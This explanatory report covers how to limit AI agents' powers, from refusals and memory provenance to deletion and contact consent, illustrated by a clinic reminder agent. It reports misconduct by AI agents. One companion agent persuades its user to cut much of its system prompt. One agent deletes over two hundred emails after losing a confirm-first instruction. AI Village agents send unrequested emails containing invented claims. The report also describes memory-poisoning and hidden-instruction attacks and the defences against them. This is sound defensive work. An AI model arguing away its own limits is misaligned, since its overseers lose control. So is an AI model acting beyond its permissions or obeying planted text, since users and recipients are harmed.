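A gate is only as reliable as the event that triggers it. In Leon, code applies the longer wait after a refusal, but a model first has to decide whether a reply such as "maybe later" was a refusal. Miru stores the refusal in the agent's memory of its closeness to the user, and Feng and colleagues found no code that would show the user that entry. In the terms of *Proactive Service Agents*, Miru updates a belief instead of recording a revocation, as a permission ledger would.

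#### What the builders said

Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women aged 19 to 37, all recruited through one social media platform. Nine described their agents as romantic partners, and six had no programming experience before they began. The women understood the mechanisms they had set up but still experienced their agents as making their own choices. One participant had scheduled her agent to wake, and after one wake-up it searched the website of a school she had once regretted not attending. She knew that a program had woken it, but said "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment". Feng and colleagues conclude that people perceive autonomy where the configuration leaves a decision to the model.

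Participants tended to add enforced limits after something had gone wrong. One made her agent's file access read-only after it altered files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection. Another asked her agent to delete and revise a forum post that disclosed her occupation. After that, the agent generally consulted her, but the interview did not establish that any technical control required it to.

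A third participant deleted much of her system prompt at her agent's "strong suggestion", because the agent had described the prompt as too controlling. She regarded this as a joint decision. An agent that can argue for an outcome can also argue for fewer limits on itself, which weakens any limit the user can edit, whether in a prompt or another setting. A gate in code can block a model's output, but the model may still persuade a principal to remove the gate.

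The sample is small and unusual, and nobody verified the participants' accounts of their own systems. The twelve projects were also deliberately chosen, and all are open source, so they may not resemble closed-source commercial companions. The study shows that working projects put the same limit in very different places, but not how common each arrangement is. Feng and colleagues recommend that frameworks provide confirmation for individual actions, read-only modes, refusals stored as configured rules, and a default of sending nothing unless the model explicitly decides to send.

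### Placing the clinic's limits

The clinic can avoid several of these problems when it assigns its agent's powers. It withholds record fields that reminders don't use, and it supplies a messaging tool that accepts patient identifiers but not typed phone numbers. Code at the memory service checks what the agent stores and recalls. The scheduler controls when the agent runs, and the outbound channel checks each recipient and message.

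Refusals need to take effect without depending on the model. If a patient replies "stop", code can record the revocation in the permission ledger before the agent reads the message. If the reply is vaguer, code can pause further contact until a staff member has read it, so that a misreading leads to a missed reminder rather than an ignored refusal.

The remaining powers are inference in conversation and argument, and for these the clinic can rely only on instructions and the model's training. It can ask the agent not to speculate about a patient's motives or press her to attend, and it can choose a model that usually complies. If an occasional failure would be unacceptable, the clinic can withhold the power to compose messages and have the agent choose among reminders written by staff, but the agent then can't tailor encouragement to the individual patient.

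## Limiting what an agent remembers

A gate at the memory service can refuse to store or return an item, but it needs information to base that decision on. For a file, the name and the operation are usually enough. The gate needs more for a memory, because the same sentence can be useful in one context and damaging in another. "She prefers mornings" helps the clinic's agent offer a slot if the patient said it, but the stored sentence would look the same if a stranger had said it or the agent had guessed it.

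An item can pass through seven steps between its arrival and its removal, and a grant has to settle something different at each one:

| Step | What the grant specifies |
|---|---|
| Writing | Who made the statement, whom it concerns, and whether the model inferred it |
| Summarising | Which items may be combined, and what limits the result inherits |
| Retrieving | Which tasks may read the item, and who else is in the conversation |
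| Justifying an action | Which actions a statement from this source can support |
| Disclosing | Who may learn it |
| Correcting | Who may change it, and which summaries must change too |
| Deleting | When it expires, and which copies go with it |

Researchers have built and tested controls for several of these steps, mostly those for source and audience. None of their systems covers all seven.

### How stored text gains authority

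Suppose someone emails the clinic to say that a patient has a new phone number. The agent, which is allowed to update contact details, saves a note that the patient's number has changed. Weeks later it reads the note, treats it as established fact and sends the patient's reminders to a stranger. The email contained no hidden instruction and the note summarized it fairly, but the note didn't record that the patient hadn't reported the change herself.

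Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this authority collapse, in which the agent keeps a claim but loses the limits the source placed on its use. In authority laundering, someone deliberately exploits that loss so that text from an untrusted source gains standing when the agent stores and recalls it. In this literature, a statement's authority is what the statement may justify, which is distinct from a program's authority. The agent in the example is a confused deputy that acts after a delay, since the stranger could not edit the clinic's records but got the agent to do it.

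*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) identifies three ways an agent's memory can be poisoned. The agent may paraphrase untrusted text into a note, as the clinic's agent did. A trusted tool may return text that an attacker wrote. Or an attacker may plant the same claim in several places, so that the copies seem to confirm each other. A filter that searches for malicious wording will find little in any of these cases.

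To measure how often agents lose track of a source, Zhan and colleagues wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories, with the same claim in both histories of each pair. In one history, the user stated the claim. In the other, it came only from a source that could not authorise its later use, such as a third party's report or the assistant's own suggestion. They tested seven memory-writing methods, most of them adapted from widely used systems, on seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some unauthorised claims were stored as if they were authorised, and the remaining combination avoided this only by storing no unauthorised claims. On average, the methods stored 26.0% of the unauthorised claims, including 17.8% stored as if they were authorised, so about two-thirds of the stored claims had lost their source.

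When given memories of this kind with no source attached, models took the unauthorised action in 50.3% of cases on average. In a test that covered both writing memories and acting on them, storing a source label with each memory cut the rate from 16.9% to zero. Agents completed only about 40% of legitimate tasks with or without the labels, though this score also reflects facts that the writers had failed to store.

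Permissions stored in memory can also be lost or altered without any attacker. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, describe an email agent that compressed its context in February 2026, lost its owner's instruction to confirm before acting, and deleted over two hundred messages. In one of their test cases, a buyer is allowed to order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, and a later amendment removes the coffee. An accounting record then lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The model maintaining the memory copies that category into the permission, and the agent later places a $6,000 order for refreshments.

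In their tests, such false permissions appeared for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests, and the models that read the memory acted on them in 99.0% of trials. Agents carried out 0.8% of unauthorised requests when a model wrote structured memory in one pass over the full history, but 27.7% when it revised its earlier memory step by step without rereading the history. Rebuilding the memory from the full history every three steps lowered this to 4.3%, but the improvement didn't last. In a smaller test on purchasing tasks, the rate was 2.5% when the rebuild came last and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed it. These results are a good reason to keep permissions outside the agent's memory, in a ledger like the one *Proactive Service Agents* proposes.

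### Authority no higher than the source

The usual remedy is a rule that memory may not upgrade its source. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, call it non-amplification. If a claim *c* in memory draws on sources *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, then

authority(*c*) ≤ min{authority(*s*₁), …, authority(*s*ₙ)}.

A summary may not carry more authority than its sources unless a recorded approval is tied to the same user, target and kind of action. This rule applies attenuation to statements.

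Xu and colleagues built the rule into a Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF). It ranks sources in six levels, from lowest to highest: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. The platform assigns the level based on the channel through which the text arrived, so a model can't raise it by writing "user-confirmed" into a note. Before a tool call runs, ordinary code finds the memories that supplied its arguments and takes the lowest level among them. Reading requires only external material, navigation requires user history, and sending, buying or changing a credential requires user confirmation. The clinic's agent could therefore show staff the emailed phone number, but it couldn't text that number until someone had confirmed it.

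With memories written by the open model Qwen2.5-14B, an unprotected agent carried out the attacker's action in 93.3% of 30 synthetic cases and 49.0% of 96 cases based on AgentDojo. With PPMF, no attack succeeded in either set, and the agent carried out all 36 legitimate actions that a user had confirmed. The design needed both its provenance records and its gate. The gate alone blocked nearly all legitimate actions. Almost every synthetic attack succeeded when notes described their sources in words but no gate enforced those descriptions.

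The results depend on the platform's records being right. When Xu and colleagues forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. When they marked 10% of risky actions as safer than they were, 11.2% of attacks succeeded. Removing 20% of the provenance records let no attacks through but cut legitimate success to 81.4%, because the gate treats a missing record as untrusted. Xu and colleagues didn't measure how carefully people confirm actions after weeks of being asked.

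Louck applies the same principle with a different exception. An action based on untrusted memory may proceed if two independent trusted parties, such as a company registry and a bank, supply the same value, or if the user approves that action. Copies of one web page don't count as independent. A program checked all 3,270 reachable states of a small model of this design and found no violation. Louck gives a partly manual argument for larger models. In tests on eight AI models, no attack succeeded, and legitimate tasks that had the required corroboration still worked.

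### SAFE-Mem's three labels

A strict rule about sources can discard a great deal of useful memory. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, instead let one item serve some requests and not others. Each claim in memory has three labels:

- **Kind** is what the claim would bind if the agent adopted it. The five kinds, from weakest to strongest, are description, attribute, preference, rule and permission.
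- **Authority** is the strongest kind that the claim's source can establish. The agent's principal can establish any kind. A web page or email can establish only a description, meaning a record of what it said. Another person in the conversation can establish an attribute, meaning a fact about someone.
- **Scope** is the person over whom that authority holds. What one person says carries authority over that person alone.

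A claim's effective level is the lower of the first two labels:

level(*c*) = min(kind(*c*), authority(*c*)).

When a request arrives, a model classifies what kind of claim the answer needs and whom the request is about. Code then filters the memory before ranking it. A claim enters the model's context only if its level is at least as high as the request needs. For anything above a description, the claim's scope must also cover the person concerned.

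In Li and colleagues' worked example, Alice asks her assistant to summarise a review of password managers and to remember that her team buys only services hosted in the EU. A hidden line in the review claims that the team has approved a product called LockNest. SAFE-Mem stores Alice's statement as a rule with her authority, and the approval only as a claim from the page. If Alice asks three weeks later what was in the review, the assistant can report the claim about LockNest. If she asks which password manager to roll out, the model receives her rule about EU hosting but not the claim.

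Li and colleagues tested the system on MPBench, a collection of 3,241 attacks and 2,999 harmless cases in which an agent stores what it reads and answers a later request. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Things users asked it to remember that it recalled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 79.5% |
| RandEC, the best content-based defence here | 27.3% | 72.3% |
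| Louck's rule, applied to every item from outside | 2.4% | 9.6% |
| SAFE-Mem | 6.2% | 85.9% |

Louck's rule did badly on recall because most of what users asked the agent to keep arrived alongside outside text, and the strict version withheld all of it. With SAFE-Mem, attacks on three newer models succeeded between 1.5% and 2.6% of the time. Li and colleagues also rewrote every attack to target SAFE-Mem's design, for instance by forging the account owner's signature or a request to remember, and this raised the success rate by at most 1.4 percentage points.

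With SAFE-Mem, an agent using GPT-4o-mini wrote the injected claim to memory in 57.6% of attacks but retrieved it for the later request in only 2.8%. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 6.2% of the time when unsuitable claims were withheld from the model, but 19.6% of the time when Li and colleagues showed it those claims labeled as mere descriptions.

A test on hospital records is closer to the clinic's problem. Several users shared one memory, and one of them planted reasoning in it that led the agent to fetch the wrong patient's records for another user. With SAFE-Mem, the agent still drafted code for the wrong patient on 72.4% of the victim's questions, but the gate blocked all of those calls because the patient identifier came from another user's entries. Without the scope check, 44.4% of the attacks ran. Giving each user a separate memory also stopped all the attacks, but it lost 71.4%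 of the memories that harmless questions would have retrieved, compared with 2.0% for SAFE-Mem.

Some of the remaining errors matter for an agent that serves people. In harmless cases where a document only suggested something about the user, agents with SAFE-Mem still asserted it as true about half the time. On a different test of long conversations, the system raised overall accuracy from 45.2% to 58.2% but lowered accuracy on questions about the user's preferences from 33.3% to 16.7%, though there were only 30 of these questions. And if the assistant persuades someone to say "remember that", the claim gains that person's authority.

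### Memory bound to an audience

An agent can reveal a correctly sourced memory to the wrong person. For example, a patient's remark about a difficult week can be true and correctly attributed to her, but her husband may have no business hearing it. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, Liu (2026) has the agent record each item with an audience, which is everyone present at the time. The agent may later use the item only if everyone in the current conversation belongs to that audience, or *V* ⊆ *A*, where *V* is the set of people now present and *A* is the item's audience.

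If Alice and Bob both hear a fact in a group chat, the agent may recall it when it talks to Bob alone. But it must not repeat to the group what Alice told it privately. Only people allowed to see both conversations may see a summary that draws on them, which here means Alice and the agent's owner. The owner can widen an item's audience through an explicit grant, but the grant doesn't cover summaries made from that item. If the system can't tell who is present, it uses only public items.

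The check happens before the model reads anything, because filtering the reply would be too late to keep a forbidden fact from the model. Liu generated 10,000 simulated histories of conversations among several people. Two separately built versions of the system assembled 200,000 contexts for the model, and none contained a forbidden item. This follows from the rule, so the test confirms only that the code applies the rule correctly. Ordinary retrieval, which ignored who was present, included at least one forbidden item in 82% of its contexts.

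Privacy restrictions did not reduce recall in this test. The audience-bound systems placed 97.2% of the relevant, permitted evidence among the first five results, compared with 74.0% for a separate memory for each conversation and 67.4% for ordinary retrieval, where facts about other people took up places. A simpler system that ranked everything first and then removed forbidden items did exactly as well as Liu's, so the test gives no evidence that the order of those two steps affects recall. Liu also expected fewer answers that confused one person with another, but the counts, zero against seven in about 10,000, were too low to show whether this was true.

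These limits depend on knowing who is present. In a small study with faulty identity information, a system that assumed the best about who was present exposed forbidden items in 11 of 13 opportunities. Three cautious policies exposed none, but they withheld between 11 and 27 of the 43 items that people were entitled to see. The clinic's weak point is the telephone, because a number identifies only a handset, and the patient's daughter may answer it.

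Restricting a memory's audience also doesn't restrict the purposes it is used for. If a patient mentions her divorce while rebooking, she is in the audience for that fact, so Liu's rule would let the agent raise it in next month's reminder. Liu leaves norms about purpose out of scope, along with the question of which actions a memory may justify. A clinic would also need a check like SAFE-Mem's and a list of permitted purposes for each field.

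### Which memories need approval

These designs all let a person approve an exception. How often the agent should ask is harder to decide.

One policy is to have the person approve every lasting memory. The agent then keeps nothing the person hasn't seen, and the rule is simple to audit. But the person has to approve each memory before anyone knows how the agent will use it, and may stop reading the prompts carefully if they come often. The alternative is to let the agent keep ordinary memories without asking, and require approval only when a memory would have consequences.

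In *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the agent's main model holds only opaque handles to untrusted memories. A person or a verifying model must approve the exact content before it reaches a sensitive tool or the main model. On Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of memory attacks that lie dormant until a later session, Jiang and colleagues observed no successful attacks when models did the verifying. However, once a value is approved for a tool, the agent may use it with that tool again, whatever the task, purpose or date. A phone number approved for one reminder would remain approved for every later message. In Louck's design, a user's approval works only once, for a named tool, value and amount, so the user sees more prompts but the agent has less standing authority.

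One companion-agent prototype, built and tested by its developer, currently requires human approval for every lasting change. The developer argues for tiers instead. Changes to the agent's core identity and values, such as what it will not do and who has the final say, would need explicit approval. The agent could accumulate preferences, recurring themes and tone without approval, provided the user can see and correct them. The developer reasons that friends don't ask permission to remember how someone takes their coffee, and that asking would make the relationship bureaucratic. The tiered design is still an open question.

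Tiers seem the better choice for most agents, but their value depends on what puts a memory in the upper tier. Sorting memories by use is safer than sorting them by topic. "She gets anxious before visits" sounds like harmless background, yet an agent could use it to decide how hard to press her. For an agent with a narrow job, sorting by use is also practical, because ordinary code can attach the rule to a field. If a model does the sorting instead, it will make some errors. SAFE-Mem's classifier agreed with human labels on the exact kind of claim a request needed in 84.7% of cases with GPT-5.6-terra and 68.7% with GPT-4o-mini.

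### What withholding memory does for the person

All these controls protect information. People also worry that an agent that remembers them will draw them in, and it's less clear that withholding memory helps with that.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a five-day randomised trial with 992 participants and 4,960 conversations (*Tailored to you*, 2026). Each day, participants spent 15 to 20 minutes talking with a chatbot about a relationship topic, such as setting boundaries. One group's chatbot remembered nothing between sessions, a second group's received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third group's received a profile drawn from a survey that participants had completed beforehand. Participants rated the second and third chatbots as considerably more personalised than the first.

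The effects below are in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), where 0.2 is conventionally small.

| Outcome | Change per session, all groups | Difference made by personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.19 | None detected |
| Perceived competence | +0.15 | None detected |
| Perceived usefulness | +0.12 | None detected |
| Self-reported depth of conversation | +0.12 | None detected |
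| Pieces of personal information shared | +0.13 | A further +0.08 per session with memory |
| Acceptance of the chatbot's advice | +0.08 | Lower after the first session: −0.35 with memory, −0.41 with a profile |

Repeated exposure explained several of these changes better than personalisation did. Closeness rose by 0.19 per session, or roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation from the first session to the fifth, and it rose about as much when the chatbot remembered nothing. Averaged over the week, the memory group felt 0.03 closer than the group without memory, and the profile group felt 0.08 closer. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

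Memory did seem to affect what people disclosed. The researchers counted disclosures in the messages and found that they grew faster in the memory group, although participants didn't report more intimate conversations. This group also accepted somewhat more of the AI's plausible suggestions in a final task (0.17), but no more of its impossible ones. Both findings come from exploratory analyses that weren't corrected for the number of comparisons, so they need further testing.

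The lower acceptance of advice at the start is odd because the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. The chatbot did have instructions on how to personalise, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that these may explain the difference.

The two kinds of personalisation also differed in how they affected people's comfort with asking friends and experts for advice. Over the week, that comfort fell in the plain and memory groups but not in the profile group. By the end, the profile group was more comfortable asking experts than the plain group was (0.29). The difference for friends was similar in size (0.25) but narrowly missed statistical significance.

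The trial had no group that stayed away from chatbots, so it can't fully separate the effects of exposure from those of time passing or of answering the same questions every day. Akbulut and colleagues planned it to detect effects of about 0.30, so it could have missed smaller ones. They also told the models to use what participants had stated and not to speculate, so the results don't cover an agent that stores its own inferences about someone. The trial lasted five days, while people use companion agents for months.

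Given those limits, the trial suggests that withholding memory would do little to slow attachment over a week of daily use. Limiting how often the agent talks to someone looks more promising, though the trial didn't test that. The stronger reason to withhold memory is that an agent can't leak or misuse information it doesn't have, and people may tell an agent that remembers them more than they realise.

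### Correcting and deleting

A user who asks an agent to forget something usually expects it to be erased. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that most systems that forget at all do so by decay, which ranks old records lower so they come up less often, though the right question can still retrieve them. Other systems delete the record the user can see but keep the summaries made from it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists other places where copies survive, including conversation logs, search indexes, shared stores and audit records.

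The summaries are a large part of the problem, because the model wrote them and the user may never have seen them. In experiments for *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a small model maintained an agent's memory of conversations containing 35 planted secrets. It copied 14 of the secrets word for word into other memories, and the topic of 22. Even without a copy, the remaining conversation can reveal a secret. *MemCut* (2026) tested 456 invented secrets, each with related evidence elsewhere in the conversation. After the original disclosure and ten further turns picked out by a model were deleted, a reader given the surviving evidence could still recover 39% to 76% of the secrets, depending on the set-up.

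*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three things that can remain after deletion: readable text, influence on the agent's later decisions, and material from which someone could reconstruct the original. Deleting the raw record removes only the readable text, and only from the place where that record was stored.

*Forget the Lineage* proposes encrypting each memory with a key that depends on the keys of everything it came from, so that destroying one source's key makes every memory derived from it unreadable. This is thorough, but it can destroy far more than the user wanted to forget. In a typical system that summarises whole sessions and rereads its earlier summaries, one summary draws on over 100 turns. Deleting just 1% of the turns there would make 74.8% of the memories built from them unreadable. A summary built from 137 turns, for example, has about a 75%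 chance of including at least one from a random 1%. Fewer memories would be lost if each summary drew on fewer sources.

Corrections must also reach everything derived from the corrected information. In Liu's design, once any of an item's sources is superseded or revoked, the item and everything derived from it become unusable. The rule would take effect the next time the agent assembles a context. Liu hasn't evaluated it, and the design doesn't cover physical erasure.

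No design can take back information that an agent has already shared, and Miller's membrane had the same limit. If the agent mentions a patient's appointment to her brother, the clinic can delete the record, the summary and the log, but the brother will still know about the appointment.

### The clinic's grants, field by field

For these reasons, the clinic's agent would keep a short list of fields instead of a free-form profile. The list is an illustration that nobody has tested.

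| Field | Accepted from | Purpose | Who may receive it | Kept until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred appointment time | The patient | Offering a slot | The patient and booking staff | She changes it or leaves |
| Text or call | The patient | Choosing the channel | The patient and booking staff | She changes it or leaves |
| Appointment time | The booking system | One reminder | The patient | The appointment ends |
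| New phone number | Anyone, as a report | Asking staff to check it | Booking staff | Staff confirm or reject it |
| Refusal of texts | The patient | Blocking texts | The outbound gate and staff | She withdraws it, or the agent is shut down |
| Reason for the visit | Nobody | None | Nobody | Never stored |
| Remark made in distress | The patient | Alerting staff at once | Clinical staff | The alert is delivered |
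| Guess about why she missed a visit | Nobody | None | Nobody | Never stored |

The agent can record a patient's preferred appointment time without approval, because she stated it herself and a mistake would do little harm. If her husband calls to say she'd rather come in the evening, the agent can pass on his report but can't change her recorded preference. Staff must approve a new phone number and should check it with the patient in person or through the old number, because a wrong number would send her appointment messages to someone else.

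The patient's refusal belongs in the permission ledger rather than in SAFE-Mem's labels. Those labels give full authority only to the agent's principals, and a patient is a recipient, so by default her "stop texting me" would count as a fact about her and not as a rule the agent must follow. The clinic could treat each patient as a principal for statements about herself, but the ledger is simpler.

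Short, separate fields also make deletion easier. When a patient leaves, the clinic can delete her preferences without having to pick them out of a summary of a hundred conversations, though it also has to clear the conversation logs and backups. It can't take back a reminder that her family has already read on her phone, so the reminder gives a time and the clinic's number but leaves out the department's name.

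## Limiting whom an agent may contact

The capability model suits outreach well because every message needs an address and a channel, and software can hold both for the agent. The clinic's agent can remind a patient of her appointment without seeing her phone number. Ordinary code creates an object that stores the number and a connection to the text-message service, then gives the agent a reference to that object. The agent can text a patient only if it has a reference to her object.

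The gate has to hold the channel as well as the address, because many addresses are public and an agent with an ordinary mail tool can write to any address it finds. If the agent's only channel accepts only references, not raw addresses, the agent can't send a message to a phone number it finds in an old email.

### The recipient's consent

The clinic can give any program access to the files it owns, but it has no such right to its patients' attention. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that an authorised delegate needs no new entitlement because it exercises one its principal already holds. The paper is defending people's right to send agents to websites they may visit themselves. The same reasoning limits outreach, because a principal with no claim on a stranger's time has none to delegate. A sound contact grant therefore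 needs two approvals. The clinic decides what its agent may send, the patient decides what she will receive, and the agent sends only messages that both allow.

Current agent protocols provide little support for the second approval. According to *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026), MCP and the Agent2Agent protocol can establish who may call a service but keep no record of the terms the caller accepted. *Anumati* adds a consent record that names the exact version of the terms and can lapse when they change. The proposal concerns agents that accept the terms of other agents' services, but a clinic could keep a similar record of the wording each patient agreed to. If the clinic later wanted to send a patient offers for flu jabs, the record would show that she had agreed only to appointment messages.

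Such a record proves that someone agreed, but not that she understood. Kadaboina built a versioned terms-of-service system for a consumer company, and people spent a median of under four seconds on its acceptance screen. A patient who ticks a box on a registration form probably gives it similar attention, so the clinic should make it easy to refuse later instead of relying on the tick.

### Consent rules in the United States and the European Union

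The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 requires callers to get consent before using an autodialer or an artificial or recorded voice for most calls to mobile phones. Marketing calls of this kind need written consent. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in February 2024 that an AI-generated voice counts as artificial. The FCC exempts healthcare providers' appointment reminders if they cost the patient nothing, go to a number the patient supplied, and come at most once a day and three times a week. Since April 2025, its rules have let people withdraw consent in any reasonable way and given callers up to ten business days to comply.

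The FCC treats texts as calls under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, but in 2021 the Supreme Court limited the Act's definition of "autodialer" to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. The autodialer rules therefore probably don't cover an agent that texts named patients from a list, though the Act does cover the same agent if it phones them with a synthetic voice. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 is weaker, letting businesses send commercial email to strangers until they opt out.

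In the European Union, Article 13 of the ePrivacy Directive requires prior consent for marketing by automated call, email or text. A business may promote its own similar products to existing customers without consent if it lets them refuse easily and free of charge, both when it collects their details and in every message. A clinic's appointment reminder is not marketing, but the clinic still needs a lawful basis under the General Data Protection Regulation for using the patient's number.

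Both bodies of law were written for companies that sell things or call in bulk. Neither the US rules nor Article 13 requires consent for a single thank-you email from an agent to a stranger, because the email sells nothing. The clinic's gate can be stricter than the law, for instance by acting on a refusal at once instead of within ten days.

### Consent as a capability: OcapPub

*OcapPub* (Lemmer-Webber, 2019) proposes applying object capabilities to ActivityPub, a protocol that lets independently run social-media servers, such as those running Mastodon, exchange messages. ActivityPub doesn't specify how a server should decide whether a sender may reach someone. *OcapPub* would make each connection a capability that the recipient hands out, so knowing someone's address would no longer be enough to write to them. For example, when Alice joins a group for pixel artists, she gives the group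 its own capability to deliver posts to her. If the group misuses it, she can revoke it without affecting her other connections.

Strangers have no such capability, and each person sets the terms for first contact. Alice might accept nothing from strangers, or send their messages to a moderator's queue. She might also require Bob to attach two "postage stamps". If she likes his message, she can refund the stamps and give him a capability to write for free in future. If he is a spammer, she keeps them. If she is being harassed, she can require more stamps or close her public inbox, and people she already trusts can still reach her.

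The last of Miller's four ways to acquire a reference is introduction, in which someone gives Bob a reference they already hold, much as people pass on a friend's phone number. An agent would be introduced to a new recipient by somebody who already has a connection to that recipient, and the agent's own search results would not count as an introduction.

Lemmer-Webber explains why lists of blocked or approved senders make a poor foundation. Blocking works while there are few bad senders. Once anyone can create an account or server in minutes, administrators have to keep finding and blocking new ones, so they start to share block lists. They then quarrel over who belongs on the lists, and some servers are listed without knowing why. Tired administrators switch to allowing only a few servers they know. As others do the same, small servers lose their audience and the network becomes centralised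 again. Lists also treat a server as a community, although one person may belong to several communities with different norms. *OcapPub* still accepts blocking and content filters as useful additions.

The argument applies fairly strongly to agents, since software creates accounts faster than people do. Postage is a less complete answer because, although it deters senders who write to thousands of people for a tiny return, a company with a marketing budget may gladly pay it. Alice can raise her price, but that would also turn away a student with a good question.

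*OcapPub* follows the rule "We must not claim we can prevent what we can not." Alice can ask Bob to keep a message private, and his software can remind him, but no protocol can stop him from copying text he has read. If the interface led Alice to believe otherwise, she might tell him something she would have kept to herself. A designer can still prohibit what the software can't prevent, and enforce the prohibition by other means. For example, a therapist can lose her licence for gossiping about her patients, though nothing physically stops her from doing it.

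The paper is unfinished. Its sections on sending a direct message and on controlling who can send you messages are only headings, and it includes no trial of stamps or introductions. The parts it develops, such as the revocable and use-limited proxies, are based on capability patterns that were already well understood.

### Who may choose the recipient

A recipient who has agreed to be contacted can still be the wrong one for the task, especially if an attacker chose them. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) attributes the problem to letting anything an agent reads, whether the user's request, a tool's manual or a downloaded document, supply any argument of a tool call.

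In their example, a user selects two PDFs and asks an agent to extract the tables, save them as spreadsheets, and open one issue (a public report) in a named repository on the code-hosting site GitHub. One of the PDFs contains a hidden instruction to open the issue in an attacker's repository instead. A list of permitted tools doesn't prevent this, because the agent needs permission to open issues to do what the user asked. The agent could also choose the wrong repository without an attack, by mistaking a table header for the repository's name.

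Their system, INTENTCAP, gives each field of a call a single owner. There are four possible owners:

- The user's request supplies the goal, the selected objects, the destinations and any approvals.
- Workflow instructions supply the procedure.
- The tool's description supplies the form of the call and the scope of its credentials.
- The runtime environment, which includes documents, web pages and tool results, supplies observed values.

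A language model drafts a short-lived lease for the call and fills in these fields. It must point to the words in the user's request from which it copied the repository's name. Ordinary code then checks every field before the call runs. The PDF may supply the spreadsheet's cells and part of the issue's text, but the checker refuses the attacker's repository because it appears nowhere in the user's request. The lease covers one issue and expires on use.

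Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four existing benchmarks, and the checker accepted no unsafe ones. It also covered all 3,813 harmless reference actions in a customer-service set. To test whether separate ownership mattered, they merged the four sources into one trusted source. The checker then wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused (94%). When they merged particular pairs of sources instead, it wrongly accepted 43% to 50%.

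These were recorded events, so the results show that the ownership rule works when the labels are right. Zheng and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how often attacks on a complete agent succeed and to study attacks designed to corrupt the labels or the leases. Their prototype handles the awkward case of a user pasting web page text into a request by not letting text of uncertain origin determine a destination.

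The clinic's difficulty is different because no user types each patient's name for its five o'clock job. The names come from the booking system, which counts as runtime environment. INTENTCAP allows for a user-authorised selector, so the clinic could authorise the rule "patients with an appointment tomorrow", and code could apply it to the bookings before the model reads anything. AGENTCAP achieves a similar result by letting developers mark fields of their own application as trusted. The booking system's patient identifier could be trusted but the free-text note beside it would not be.

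Some tasks need a recipient that nobody foresaw. In *ToolFence* (2026), a second model reviews requests for permissions the agent didn't start with, and is instructed to deny any that depend on a recipient the agent made up. This instruction is sensible, but a model may misapply it, so a check in code should come first.

### A contact grant for the clinic

Put together, these ideas give a grant for one patient and one appointment. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested it.

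| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Holder | The reminder agent, which may not delegate the grant |
| Recipient | Patient 1187, chosen by code from tomorrow's bookings |
| Purpose | Reminder of Thursday's appointment at 10:30 |
| Channel | Text to the number on file, which the agent can't see |
| Hours | 9:00 to 19:00 |
| Number | Two messages at most |
| Expiry | Thursday at 10:30 |
| Revocation | By the patient or by clinic staff |
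| Consent | Her agreement to appointment texts, with its date and wording |

At five o'clock on Wednesday, code creates the grant and passes the agent a reference to it. When the agent tries to send a message, the outbound gate looks up the patient's consent, then checks the grant's hours, expiry and remaining count. The gate reduces the count before it hands the message to the phone company, so a crash between those steps may lose a reminder but can't produce a third one. *OcapPub* gives a party-planning example of the same technique, in which Carol may add guests to Alice's list through a proxy that accepts only three names.

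Expiry matters most here because it ends a forgotten grant when the appointment starts. Rebooking the patient creates a new grant. *DelegateGuard* implements a grant format with many of the same fields, including a holder, a purpose, permitted destinations and a revocation switch. Its implementation has no expiry time, though deployments can add one. A grant to contact someone needs an expiry time because the reason for writing usually ends on a known date.

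Purpose is the field a gate can check least reliably. *DelegateGuard* writes purposes as labels in a hierarchy, so "reminders/appointment" would fall within "reminders". Comparing labels stops an agent from using a reminder grant for a message it has labelled as a survey. The agent could still put survey questions in a message labelled as a reminder, so a clinic that needs certainty would have to set the wording in advance.

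Replies need a separate rule, because an agent that has used both messages couldn't answer if the patient texted back to ask where to park. The gate could allow one reply to each message she sends, so that she controls how long the exchange lasts. A US clinic that relied on the FCC's exemption would also have to limit unprompted messages to one a day.

The grants for a day's 40 appointments allow at most 80 messages, all to the same 40 people. An agent with an ordinary mail or messaging tool and the patient list could write to all 2,000 patients in one run, sending 25 times as many messages. It could then repeat the run or write to people who have never been patients. The only limit would be the mail provider's daily quota, which the provider set to protect its own network.

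### Unrequested emails from the AI Village

The AI Village is a public experiment by the non-profit Sage, in which agents pursue open-ended goals together. Each agent has its own computer and a full Google account, including email. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that one goal in 2025 was to reduce global poverty. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool for checking eligibility for benefits, and the Claude agents tried to promote it to charities. Another goal was to create a popular puzzle game, which they promoted to games journalists. In two weeks they tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained errors or invented claims. They had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. A rule that agents may only email addresses given in the user's request would have blocked all of these emails, including those sent to real addresses.

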